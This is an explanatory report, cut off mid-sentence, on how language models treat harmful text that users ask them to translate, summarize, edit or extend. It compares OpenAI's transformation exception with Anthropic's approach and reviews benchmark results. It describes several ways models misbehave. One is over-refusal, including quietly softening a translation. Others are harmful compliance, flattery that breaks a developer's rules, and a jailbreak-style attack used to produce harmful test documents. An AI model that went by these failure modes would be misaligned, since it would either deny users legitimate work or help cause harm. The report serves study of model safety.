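# Safety when harmful content is embedded in translation, summarization or coding tasks

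## What changes when harmful material is the object of a task?

People ask large language models questions, but they also give them existing text to work on, such as a letter to translate or a report to shorten. A task is a transformation if its output derives mainly from material the user provides. Translating, summarizing, paraphrasing, editing, classifying and reformatting are all transformations.

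People routinely ask chatbots to transform existing text. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages to ChatGPT by topic and found writing among the three most common. About two-thirds of the writing tasks modify text that the user supplied, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, an account of the same research. Writing fell from 36 to 24 percent of messages over the period studied (Harvard Gazette, 2025), so requests to transform text would make up roughly one message in six by the end of that period.

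Nearly all the text and code that users give models to work on is harmless, but some is harmful, and safety training did not address this problem at first. Developers train models to refuse requests for dangerous content, but here the user already has the content and asks for routine work on it.

### The instruction and the material

A user who asks a model how to make a weapon is making an openly harmful request. If another user pastes in a document that explains how to make the weapon and asks for a French translation, the instruction is innocent but the text is harmful.

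The task instruction is what the user asks the model to do, considered apart from the supplied content, which is the text, code or file the user provides for the model to work on. A model exercises task-level judgment if it decides whether to help by looking at what the instruction asks for, and content-level judgment if it also looks at what the supplied content contains. Either kind of judgment is enough for the model to refuse the first user. Task-level judgment gives it no reason to refuse the second. With content-level judgment, the model could recognise that the document describes a weapon and still have good reason to translate it.

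Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They call a task harmful when its intent violates a developer's usage policies whatever text comes with it, and harmless when the instruction alone seems to violate nothing. They also hold that a model should stop work when it meets harmful material and report it, as they expect a conscientious person would. This is a separate moral claim, and it fits some professions badly, as the example of the court translator below will show.

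*ASIDE* (2025), a paper on model architecture, puts the distinction another way: the instruction determines a function, and the data is the input to that function. "Translate into French" can be applied equally well to a recipe or a weapons manual. The safety of the result depends on both the instruction and the data.

The distinction between instruction and content is less clear inside a model, which receives both as one stream of text. *ASIDE* proposes marking the two differently from the model's first layer onward, because existing models do not separate them reliably. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested whether models would execute instructions placed inside text that they were only meant to process. The best model kept the two apart in 73.2 percent of cases and the worst in 13.3 percent. Those models are now outdated, and the test measured a different problem, in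 which a model obeys text that it should only have processed, whereas with the weapons document the model processes the text exactly as the user asked and the concern is the result.

### One document, seven requests

Suppose a user has a document in English, a few pages long, on how to make a weapon of any kind. The document is clumsily written, contains mistakes, and omits at least one necessary step. The user might ask a model for any of seven things.

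| Request | What the answer contains | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Classify it | A label, such as "weapons" | A verdict on the text |
| Summarize it | The main points | A choice of what matters |
| Translate it | The whole text in another language | Command of that language |
| Polish it | The whole text in better prose | Clearer wording and order |
| Correct its errors | The text without its mistakes | Technical knowledge of what is wrong |
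| Fill its gaps | The text with the missing step | Technical content that the document lacked |
| Extend it | The text and further sections | New technical content beyond the document's scope |

The model contributes more further down the list. In the first four rows, it contributes reading and language skills. From the fifth row on, its contribution is technical, and the user gets instructions that work better than the ones they supplied. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, divides the list at about this point with a transformation exception, which lets a model transform user-supplied material that it may not produce itself.

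The distinction is less sharp than it appears in the table. To polish an ambiguous sentence, a model has to choose one reading, and if it chooses the right one, it has corrected the document. A good summary of a rambling text may be easier to follow than the original.

It also matters how much of the document reappears in the answer, which is not proportional to how much the model adds. In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the same harmful documents to Llama 2 models under eight conditions, including summarization, translation, sentiment analysis and restoring capital letters to lower-case text. The summaries, translations and recapitalized texts were the most harmful, and the sentiment labels were much less so. The models are long out of date, but this pattern depends more on the tasks than on the models, because the word "negative" cannot contain a set of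 instructions. Recapitalization is the clearest example of an answer that reproduces much and adds little, since the model supplies only capital letters and the output is about as dangerous as the input.

Chu and colleagues tried to measure where the content of a harmful answer came from. They sorted nine tasks by how far each relies on the user's text, ran them on nine models, and gave every harmful answer a groundedness score from 1 (nothing in it comes from the source) to 5 (all of it does). As expected, translation scored high, averaging 4.94, while writing posts on the document's topic, which leaves most of the work to the model, averaged 3.19. But extension, where the user explicitly asks for more than the document contains, averaged 4.84, almost as high as translation. Perhaps the models padded their answers without adding new content, or perhaps the scorer, a small language model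 called Mistral-7B-Instruct, gave high marks to any addition that agreed with the source. The scores distinguish the tasks at the two ends of the list, but they don't show the point at which a model starts to contribute something dangerous.

A model can contribute to a task without causing added harm, meaning harm attributable to its output beyond what the user could already have caused with the supplied document alone.

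### Who sends the request

Five people might paste in this document and type the same words.

- A moderator at a social network has found it in a post and needs to know what it is. Moderation is an established use of language models: *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey, covers a body of research on it.
- A journalist is writing about the group that circulated it.
- A court translator has to render it for a trial. The translation must be complete, because lawyers on both sides will argue over the wording.
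- A curious reader came across it online and cannot read English well.
- Someone intends to build the weapon, and cannot read English well either.

The model usually can't verify who it is dealing with. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them, so that each answer works more like a policy than an individual decision. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

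When the exercise is applied to the seven requests, the crowd varies by row. Moderators need classification every day. Court translators need the third row but not the fifth, because a translator who corrects the mistakes in an exhibit has falsified it. When the request is to fill in the missing step, it is hard to think of many people in the crowd who need the answer for an innocent purpose, though a few may exist, such as a weapons inspector.

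A model can err through harmful compliance, which is doing work it should have declined, or through over-refusal, which is refusing, diluting or censoring a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Over-refusal is easy to mistake for caution. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and its examples of overcautious behaviour include doing a watered-down version of a task without saying so and misjudging a request as harmful based on superficial features. For the court translator, a silently softened translation is worse than a refusal, because after a refusal they at least know to look for help elsewhere.

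### How models learn to refuse

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency but no particular tendency to follow instructions. To add that tendency, they use instruction tuning, which continues the training on examples that pair an instruction with a good answer. Many of the standard examples are classic language tasks such as summarization. The next stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare alternative answers from the model, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly.

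Training can teach a model to refuse at both stages, through example answers that decline and through higher scores for declining. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how OpenAI had done this by training the model to comply fully with prompts it judged safe and refuse outright those it judged unsafe. They found the result brittle. OpenAI's o3 answered one technical question in full but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious words.

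Their alternative, which OpenAI built into GPT-5 in August 2025, moves attention from the prompt to the answer. In a first, supervised stage the model learns to consult a written safety policy and to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer that stays at a general level, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement stage each answer receives a reward

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the policy, both between 0 and 1. Because the two multiply, a severe violation (*s* = 0) earns nothing however helpful it is. A refusal that points the user to something useful might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.5, and earn 0.5. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader movement in the same direction, from bare refusals to safe answers with some use in them.

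Under this formula, whoever writes the policy decides whether the model should translate the weapons document. If the policy counts a faithful translation as a violation, *s* is low and the model learns to hold back. If the policy exempts translations of text the user supplied, the same answer scores close to the maximum.

Many services add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. Meta's Llama Guard 2 is a typical example. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), it labels a prompt or response "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category of any harmful content. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes other guards that have a middle label, "controversial", and some that check an answer in pieces as the main model writes it. A guard on the input side examines the pasted document along with the instruction, so it can catch harmful content that task-level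 judgment misses. But if it blocks every prompt that contains weapons instructions, a moderator can't use the main model to classify a document containing them.

### How studies label an answer

Researchers who test models on such requests can measure whether the model did the task or whether its answer is harmful. Fu and colleagues measured the two separately. Their "task process rate" is the share of documents on which the model followed the instruction instead of refusing. For example, a model that correctly classifies a document as being about "weapons" has complied without producing anything harmful.

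A response can also refuse a task and still be harmful. Chu and colleagues found answers in which the model declined to translate a text but then offered a "more polite" version that remained harmful, or declined to write a story but summarized the objectionable plot. Earlier studies often detected refusals by looking for stock phrases of apology, a method that would count these answers as refusals.

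They therefore labelled the content of the answers, using OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier. To check the classifier, two people independently labelled 600 answers. They agreed closely with each other (0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the classifier matched the human labels about 81 percent of the time. Given that error rate, small differences between models deserve little weight. The same classifier had also selected the harmful documents. A faithful translation repeats the content it flagged, so the classifier will tend to flag the translation too. In such a case, the harmful response rate, the share of test cases in which the output is labelled harmful, is close to the share in which the model did the task, and it does not show whether the model added any of the harm.

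Some labelling rules apply to the prompt and response together. Under one rule in *CourtGuard* (2026), an exchange is unsafe if the prompt is harmful and the response indicates compliance. This works for a direct question about weapons, but in the running example the label depends on whether the pasted document counts as part of the prompt. If it does, a one-word classification is an unsafe response. *GLiGuard* (2026) avoids this problem by treating harmful prompts and harmful responses as two separate classification tasks.

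Over-refusal has to be measured separately. Yuan and colleagues rate each answer as safe or unsafe and then rate the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4, so a needless refusal shows up as a safe answer with a low score. Chu and colleagues report that over-refusal does not occur in their data, because every document is a severe violation that no model ought to process. But translation is one of their nine tasks, and they judge each case by its text alone, with no information about who sent it, so a model that refused to help the court translator would have passed.

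## What do developers tell their models to do with harmful text a user supplies?

Under OpenAI's published rules, a model would probably be wrong to refuse to translate the weapons document for a court. The company's *Model Spec* sets out the transformation exception in a section headed "Comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content". The scope of the exception depends on how OpenAI classifies the content that its models should normally withhold.

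### Three classes of content

In the October 2025 version of the document, OpenAI (2025) sorts this content into three classes:

- Prohibited content, which the model should never produce, even by transforming text that the user supplied. The only content in this class is sexual content involving minors.
- Restricted content, which the model may produce only when it transforms material from the user. The class includes information hazards, meaning detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could hurt people. It also includes private data, copyrighted work, and political messages built to manipulate particular people or groups.
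- Sensitive content, which the model may produce in a suitable context, such as medicine, history or news, and also in transformations. Erotica, extreme gore, extremist propaganda and hate speech belong here.

The restricted class matters most for this subject, and OpenAI illustrates it with methamphetamine. A model may describe the drug in general terms and name its chemical components, but it should not give quantities, temperatures or durations, even for educational or historical purposes. If a user pastes in a recipe that already contains those figures and asks for a Spanish translation, the wording of the exception allows the model to provide it.

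How a model frames sensitive content matters when the model supplies the words. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, with an explanation of why it is harmful. OpenAI accepts a quotation that the model labels as propaganda and criticizes, but counts much the same quotation without the criticism as a violation. When the user supplies the propaganda for translation, the exception requires no commentary.

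### What the exception allows

OpenAI's exception applies to "limited requests to transform or analyze content that the user has directly provided". OpenAI does not explain what makes a request limited, but its examples are translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving grammar. It wants the model to comply with these requests even if the model would ordinarily withhold the output.

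The main condition is that any disallowed material in the answer must come from the user's text. The model should not add to it, refine dangerous details, or work out the missing parts of a document. If the text contains instructions for something harmful or illegal, the model should not clarify or correct them.

OpenAI justifies the exception mainly by saying that a user who already has a piece of content gains little from having it transformed, especially since much simpler tools can check spelling, encode text or translate. This argument is weakest for a user who can't read the document they pasted in. OpenAI also points to legitimate uses such as content moderation and annotation.

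The exception lifts only the rules on restricted and sensitive content, so the model should still withhold an answer that another rule forbids. It also covers only information, not actions, so a model that can operate a computer may not carry out a prohibited step just because doing so could be described as "translating" the user's plan into commands.

OpenAI's policies on restricted and sensitive content make no allowance for a "good cause", so a researcher can't use this exception to get new phishing emails for training a filter. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition of sensitive content, which allows a model to produce such content for educational or medical reasons. OpenAI probably means that a research purpose doesn't entitle anyone to new material that the model would otherwise withhold.

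The section has two worked examples. In one, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal locally and where to get it. In the other, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI wants the model to comply with both requests and marks a refusal as a violation.

The directory is a real exception, since a model should normally withhold private phone numbers. The cannabis question is a poor test because it contains no instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that an example in the Model Spec is often "a hard prompt near an important decision boundary". These two are much easier than the difficult cases, which involve text such as a weapons manual or a malicious program.

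### From "never refuse" to "limited requests"

The exception was once much broader. OpenAI published the first draft of the *Model Spec* in May 2024, as guidelines for the researchers and data labelers who create training examples. Instead of the three classes, the draft had a list of rules against, among other things, helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling self-harm and giving out private information. It then made an exception under which, "notwithstanding the rules stated above", the model should never refuse to transform or analyze content the user had supplied. The main condition was that the model should not add "significant, new information".

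Taken literally, this covered a manual for a biological weapon, since the rule on CBRN weapons was among the rules stated above.

The draft also advised the model to change only those aspects of a text that it was asked to change. In a live chat, the model could tell the user that other changes seemed warranted, but if a program was going to use the output, it should follow the instruction without comment. This suits the court translator, who needs any doubts about the text kept separate from the translation.

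OpenAI (2025) rewrote the exception in February 2025. "Never refuse" became "comply with limited requests", and the condition about significant new information became a requirement to output only material drawn from the user's input. A translation with one helpful technical remark might have passed the old test, but it fails the new one if the remark is itself disallowed content. This version also included the bans on inferring missing parts and correcting harmful instructions, and it explained why the exception exists. The content classes were in place by then, and the blogger thezvi summarized them at the time in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, noting that OpenAI ruled out transformations only for sexual content involving minors.

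The two examples are the same in all three versions. OpenAI narrowed the rule considerably but did not add an example of a request that the rule now excludes.

The section's wording stayed the same between February and October 2025, but its authority label changed. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in September 2025 it renamed the top level from "Platform" to "Root" and raised it above the level for its own system messages. No system message, developer or user can override a Root rule. Most Root rules forbid something, but this one requires the model to help. Read literally, it prevents a company that builds a homework tutor on OpenAI's models from telling the tutor to refuse such translations, though OpenAI may not have intended this.

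OpenAI has since released at least two more versions of the Model Spec. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18, and in August 2026 it revised its guidance on teenagers and on false premises, among other changes. Neither set of release notes mentions the transformation exception, but both refer to small edits that they do not list. OpenAI had also said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not write a blog post for every update. The exception has probably survived, but the release notes are not enough to confirm its current wording.

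### Is a translation a disguise?

OpenAI tells its models to treat disallowed content as disallowed even when it is disguised, for example by being written "in another language". Yet it also lists translation first among the transformations it permits.

The two rules are compatible. Under the disguise rule, weapons instructions in French are still weapons instructions, but the exception lets the model produce them if the user supplied the content. The model should therefore refuse a request for new instructions in French as it would one in English, but it may translate English instructions that the user pastes in. The exception does not cover sexual content involving minors, which remains prohibited in every language.

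This makes the origin of the text decisive, but the model can check only that the text is in the user's message, not whether the user found it online, wrote it, or got it from another model.

### Does correcting an error count as transforming?

OpenAI permits spell-checking and better grammar but forbids correcting or clarifying harmful instructions. Applied to the seven requests about the weapons document, its wording gives these results:

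| Request | October 2025 rule | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Classify it | Permitted by name | Little |
| Summarize it | Permitted by name | Whether a clearer order of steps counts as clarifying |
| Translate it | Permitted by name | What to do with an ambiguous sentence |
| Polish it | Grammar permitted, clarifying forbidden | Where grammar ends and clarity begins |
| Correct its errors | Spelling permitted, technical corrections forbidden | Slips that are both, such as a misplaced decimal point |
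| Fill its gaps | Forbidden | Little |
| Extend it | Forbidden if the addition is itself disallowed | Whether harmless additions, such as a history of the weapon, are acceptable |

The fourth and fifth requests can each fall on either side of the boundary, so the name of a task often doesn't determine whether the model should do it. A misplaced decimal point is a typing error, but in a list of quantities it may also be why the instructions fail. The rule's purpose suggests that the model should leave the error uncorrected.

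The model should probably not mention the mistake either. In most translation work, pointing out a figure that looks wrong is a courtesy to the client, but here it would give the user the correction. If a user asks for both a translation and a correction, the wording suggests that the model should translate the text faithfully and leave the errors in. OpenAI's general advice on mixed requests, which is to decline the prohibited help and assist with the rest, supports this.

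It is less clear how the exception applies to code. OpenAI describes the permitted tasks as operations on "user-provided text", and neither of its examples involves a program. Explaining what a malicious program does resembles summarizing. Debugging it looks like correcting harmful instructions, so a model should decline. Programmers would call converting it to another programming language a translation, but the model may have to choose new components and make them work together. A strict reader of the exception could object that the result contains material that was not in the user's input.

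### Is a file or a web page "user-provided"?

OpenAI lets the model transform only content the user includes directly, and forbids it to use a reference to retrieve disallowed content. An attached file counts as user-provided, as in the alumni directory example, but a web address or book title does not.

The exception may therefore cover an article or not, depending on how the user supplies it. If a user asks for a summary of a page of weapons instructions, the exception applies when the user copies the page into the chat but not when the user sends a link. The difference in risk is small when anyone can open the page, and OpenAI's argument from existing access seems to cover both cases. The rule makes more sense for paywalled pages and for books the model might have memorized in training, because the user may not have access to them and the model would be supplying the content.

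The distinction is less clear when a model works through a folder on the user's computer or a shared company drive. The user has given the model access to the files but may never have opened the one that contains the harmful text. OpenAI tells its models to treat any instructions inside attachments and tool outputs as information, not as orders. That rule protects against text that tries to direct the model, but it doesn't settle whether the model may translate or summarize harmful text it finds.

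### Does the exception cover weapons of mass destruction?

Read literally, OpenAI's rules let models transform instructions for making CBRN weapons if a user supplies them. OpenAI classes such instructions as information hazards, which are a type of restricted content, and it lets models transform restricted content that a user supplies. It also states that only sexual content involving minors is prohibited.

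The argument against this reading comes from the overview of the same document, where OpenAI lists "red-line principles". One is that its models should never be used to facilitate harms such as the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. Translating a working manual for someone who wants to use it would facilitate the harm in any ordinary sense. The overview is mainly for human readers, but OpenAI has explained that the statement of goals at the start of the document should help to resolve ambiguity in the rules, and it would be natural to use the red lines in the same way. The rules leave room for this because they don't define "limited".

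OpenAI also tells models to do nothing when two Root rules conflict. This doesn't help much, because the exception is built into the restricted class, so a model that applies both correctly will not find a conflict.

The literal reading fits the wording better, but OpenAI is very unlikely to want the result. The company says the *Model Spec* leaves out some internal policy distinctions, so it may have decided the question without publishing the answer.

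### What if the user reveals a harmful purpose?

The exception doesn't cover a request if the user states an intention to do harm. It also doesn't override OpenAI's rule against facilitating illicit behavior, because that rule isn't in any of the three content classes. The rule also forbids the model from improving a plan that the user provides.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with a geometry question. If a user says they are building a spherical bomb and asks for its volume, the model should refuse, even though the formula is in school textbooks. If another user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb without any sign of wanting to build one, the model should answer. OpenAI's reason is that helping the first user would implicitly endorse what they are doing.

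The transformation exception is based on added harm, which has nothing to do with endorsement. A model that follows both rules will refuse to translate the weapons document for someone who announces a plan to build the weapon, even if a free translation program could translate it. It will translate the document for the silent builder in the running example, who has the same plan but doesn't mention it, just as it will for the curious reader. It also can't try to find out about the plan, because OpenAI tells models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

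OpenAI accepts this because a model often lacks the context to judge who is misusing it. It relies partly on measures outside the model, such as blocking specific requests and monitoring accounts for unusual activity.

### How Anthropic's approach differs

OpenAI's exception depends on where the text came from, while Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the likely effects of its answer. Anthropic published its current constitution on January 21, 2026, uses it in training, and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. When Claude imagines 1,000 people sending the same request, the text's origin matters because it affects the balance of harm and benefit, since a user who already has the document usually gains less from having it transformed.

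The two approaches can give opposite answers. If a document describes a weapon that could kill thousands of people, OpenAI's wording lets the model translate it, but Claude should probably decline under Anthropic's one-in-a-million test. If the worst possible use of the document is a minor nuisance, and nearly everyone who asks has a good reason to want its mistakes fixed, Anthropic's exercise favours helping. OpenAI's exception would not allow the correction if the text counted as harmful instructions.

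Anthropic says in its outline of the constitution that it may give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific issues, including cybersecurity requests. Claude's instructions for handling a malicious program may therefore be more specific than the exercise suggests.

OpenAI has argued for specific rules, saying that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. Rules make similar requests more likely to get similar answers, and they give outsiders something definite to dispute. A model told only to be helpful and safe would decide for itself what to refuse. A court translator can read OpenAI's exception and predict that the model should translate an exhibit, which would be harder to predict if the model had to weigh competing considerations in each case.

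But the question about weapons of mass destruction shows the drawback of a rule based on the form of a request. Whoever writes such a rule has to foresee and list the cases in which following it would lead to a terrible answer. OpenAI itself doubts that explicit rules can capture everything that matters about a model's behavior. For the most dangerous documents, Anthropic's approach seems safer because it considers the severity of the harm from the start. For moderately unpleasant documents, which are much more common, OpenAI's rule gives professional users more certainty.

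### Do models follow the published rules?

Published rules describe what a developer wants, but models may behave differently. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such rules, starts from the observation that significant gaps remain. One of its examples is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, against the company's own rules.

OpenAI has since published a test of how well its models follow the *Model Spec*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover every policy section of the document, each with a note on what compliance would mean. GPT-5 Thinking reads the *Model Spec*, the conversation and the note, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. An answer counts as compliant if the median of five scores is 6 or 7. On this measure, GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent,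 and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, in 87 percent.

We can learn little about the transformation exception from these figures. Guo and Wolfe do not report a separate result for it, and 596 conversations across 225 points of policy average fewer than three per point. The conversations are everyday ones without trick questions, so they are unlikely to include many weapons manuals. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, and the highest-scoring model was the grader.

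OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the document. Training may lag behind a new version, it can't cover every situation, and a model may learn something other than what its trainers intended. OpenAI also usually writes the rules to describe how its models should behave up to three months later. The rules cover only the model, but users interact with a whole product. If ChatGPT declines to translate a text, the model may have broken the rule, or a separate safeguard may have blocked a translation the model would have produced.

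The rules also affect how to read studies of harmful compliance. Chu and colleagues count a faithful translation of a severely harmful text as a failure, but under its exception for user-supplied text, OpenAI tells its models to translate much of the same material. A high harmful response rate on translation can therefore mean that an OpenAI model is following its developer's instructions. This explanation doesn't apply when a model adds new instructions of its own to a harmful text, because OpenAI forbids that.

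## How often do models translate, summarize or edit harmful text?

In March 2026 Chu and colleagues published a test that paired harmful passages with nine routine tasks. More than a third of the answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were harmful, and translation produced harmful answers more often than any other task. In an older study by Fu and colleagues, models refused translation more often than any other task. The two studies used different models and documents and counted different things, so their rankings don't necessarily conflict.

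### Nine tasks and 1,357 passages

Chu and colleagues used CatMacaroni, a small model without safety training, to generate a large supply of harmful text. It drafted 100 harmful questions in each of ten categories. The researchers kept 50 per category, and CatMacaroni answered each one five times. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers, and these became the test passages. They average about 311 tokens, or a little over 200 words. Two people checked 400 of them and agreed after discussion that all were harmful.

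The researchers also tested whether models treat synthetic text differently from text that people wrote. They had an uncensored model rewrite 184 real 4chan posts, then compared models' answers to the original and rewritten versions. GPT-5.2 gave 3.27 harmful answers per original post and 3.20 per rewritten one, and the differences for the other models were similarly small. This suggests that models treat real and synthetic forum posts similarly, but it is weak evidence about longer or more technical documents.

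The nine tasks differ in how much of the answer comes from the passage:

- Translation (into traditional Chinese), polishing and summarization rely mostly on the passage.
- Extension, explanation and story writing combine the passage with the model's own knowledge.
- The other three rely mostly on the model. Two ask for posts about an invented ethnic group, one in the passage's style and one on its topic. The third asks for advice on spreading the passage's ideas to the public.

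The researchers call all nine tasks harmless, but that is questionable for the last three. Asking a model to write posts about an ethnic group in the style of a hateful passage is asking it for more hateful content.

Each model received every passage with each of the nine tasks, which gave 12,213 answers per model. Chu and colleagues calculated the harmful response rate for each task and counted the harmful answers for each passage, from 0 to 9. Both measures use the same answers, so the average count per passage should be nine times the average rate.

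### Results by model

The middle column below shows the published averages. The last column shows averages recalculated from the published category results, with equal weight for each of the ten categories.

| Model | Harmful answers per passage, out of nine | The same, with categories weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.035 | 3.62 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 3.942 | 4.05 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 3.868 | 3.39 |
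| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.498 | 3.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.195 | 3.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.905 | 1.75 |
| Gemma (7B) | 1.061 | 1.09 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.680 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.178 | 0.22 |

Only Qwen3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are recent. The other six models date from 2024 or earlier, and their results are history.

The weighting matters because the categories differ in size. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a paper on measuring attacks on models, recommends that studies explain how they average, because weighting requests equally can give a different result from weighting categories equally. Three of the ten categories here concern self-harm, and together they contain 43 percent of the passages. When the categories count equally, Qwen3 replaces GPT-3.5 Turbo as the worst model, and Vicuna drops below both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The four models with the lowest scores keep their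 order.

The published averages for Llama 3 are inconsistent. An average harmful response rate of 0.043 would mean 0.387 harmful answers per passage, more than twice the published 0.178. The category results also give 0.178, so that figure is probably correct. Llama 2's averages have a smaller mismatch of the same kind. Llama 3 has the lowest score whichever figure is used.

Small models sometimes fail at a task, and a failed answer is usually harmless, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model recognised the harm and declined. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a study of how models use web pages in different languages, used an automated judge to audit 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four small models. The judge classed 40 percent as genuine refusals and 51.5 percent as cases where the model deflected because of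 the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Refusals were much more common among larger models' non-harmful answers. Llama 3, Llama 2 and Gemma are all small, and one of their nine tasks was to write Chinese, so their scores may partly reflect weak Chinese.

GPT-5.2 gave many more harmful answers than GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model from the same company. Chu and colleagues conclude that newer models are not necessarily safer in this respect, but the results by category suggest a more specific explanation.

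### Results by kind of content

The table shows the average number of harmful answers per passage, out of nine.

| Category | Passages | All nine models | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 93 | 4.81 | 3.61 | 6.42 | 7.19 |
| Sexual content | 220 | 3.52 | 3.70 | 2.84 | 5.09 |
| Violence | 108 | 3.35 | 1.62 | 7.25 | 6.03 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 136 | 2.98 | 3.03 | 2.85 | 5.21 |
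| Harassment with threats | 46 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 4.57 | 4.17 |
| Self-harm | 219 | 2.02 | 1.92 | 1.86 | 2.05 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 225 | 1.99 | 0.82 | 2.94 | 0.61 |
| Harassment | 53 | 1.76 | 1.11 | 3.08 | 3.96 |
| Hate with threats | 163 | 1.37 | 0.80 | 2.29 | 2.66 |
| Hate | 94 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 1.88 |

GPT-5.2 gave about 1,750 more harmful answers than GPT-4 Turbo. Half of the increase came from the two violence categories, and about a quarter came from instructions for self-harm. GPT-5.2 did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo on sexual content and the other two self-harm categories.

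The increase on violence is hard to interpret because the classifier's definition covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which could include a faithful translation of a war memoir. OpenAI's transformation exception extends to gore, so GPT-5.2 may have been doing what OpenAI intended when it translated a violent passage.

The category for stated intent has a similar problem. It covers text in which someone says they are harming themselves or plan to. A mother who can't read such a message from her son urgently needs a translation, but a faithful one would count as a failure in the study.

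The increase on self-harm instructions is more worrying, because this is the only category defined partly by instructions and the text could help someone hurt themselves. Gemini 3 Pro gave far fewer harmful answers here, with 0.61 per passage against 7.19 for graphic violence. Such a large difference would be unlikely if the model ignored what the passages contained. It seems to take content into account to some extent, but to be far more permissive about gore than about instructions.

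None of the ten categories covers weapons, drugs, fraud or malicious software. Chu and colleagues give the example of a request to translate nuclear bomb instructions, but they did not test such passages as a category. Their results therefore don't show how often GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro would translate the weapons document in the running example. A model could easily be more careful with such a document than with a gory story, as Gemini was with self-harm instructions.

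### Results by task

| Task | Where most of the answer comes from | Average harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The passage | 0.512 |
| Summarization | The passage | 0.400 |
| Explanation | Both | 0.352 |
| Story writing | Both | 0.325 |
| Polishing | The passage | 0.319 |
| Extension | Both | 0.268 |
| Advice on spreading the ideas | The model | 0.145 |
| Posts in the same style | The model | 0.095 |
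| Posts on the same topic | The model | 0.071 |

Harmful answers were generally more common when the task relied more on the passage. We should expect this even if models refused every task equally often. A translation keeps whatever the classifier flagged in the passage, but a summary can describe a hateful text in neutral words, and a story can move away from the passage's subject.

Qwen3 had a harmful response rate of 0.956 on translation, so it translated nearly everything. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 0.614. (The text of the paper gives 0.796, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, as the highest rate on this task, but the paper's own table contradicts it.)

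The polishing result is harder to explain. Polishing should preserve almost as much of the passage as translation does, yet Qwen3's rate fell from 0.956 on translation to 0.416 on polishing. Qwen3 may have refused more often, or it may have made the passages milder. The harm labels don't distinguish between the two, although they affect the user very differently. If a novelist asked for better grammar and got a gentler scene, the study would record the distorted edit as a success.

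Models also differ widely on tasks that call for new material, which the averages don't show. When asked to write posts in the passage's style, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 0.414, against 0.052 for GPT-5.2 and 0.021 for Qwen3. Gemini's harmful posts scored only 1.78 out of 5 for groundedness, which measures how much of an answer comes from the source, so most of their content was Gemini's own. Qwen3 has a worse overall average than Gemini because it translated so much, but on this task Gemini was far more likely to write something harmful that the user didn't already have.

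On the extension task, GPT-5.2's harmful response rate was 0.354, above the average of 0.268. Its harmful extensions also had the lowest groundedness score of any model's, at 4.14. That score still means that most of the content came from the passage, but it suggests that GPT-5.2 added more of its own material than the other models did, and OpenAI's exception doesn't cover added material.

Chu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute rates because real requests differ from their test in tone, length, context and intent. They wanted to find out whether models process harmful text at all, and their evidence on that question is strong.

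### An older study with the opposite result

The results of the 2023 study by Fu and colleagues are out of date, but the study remains useful because its method was so different. The researchers used an automated attack to make Llama 2 and Vicuna answer 520 harmful requests, on subjects such as bomb-making and tax fraud, that safety-trained models would normally refuse. They varied the attack to get several answers to each request, then removed texts that were repetitive or not in English, which left 6,985 documents.

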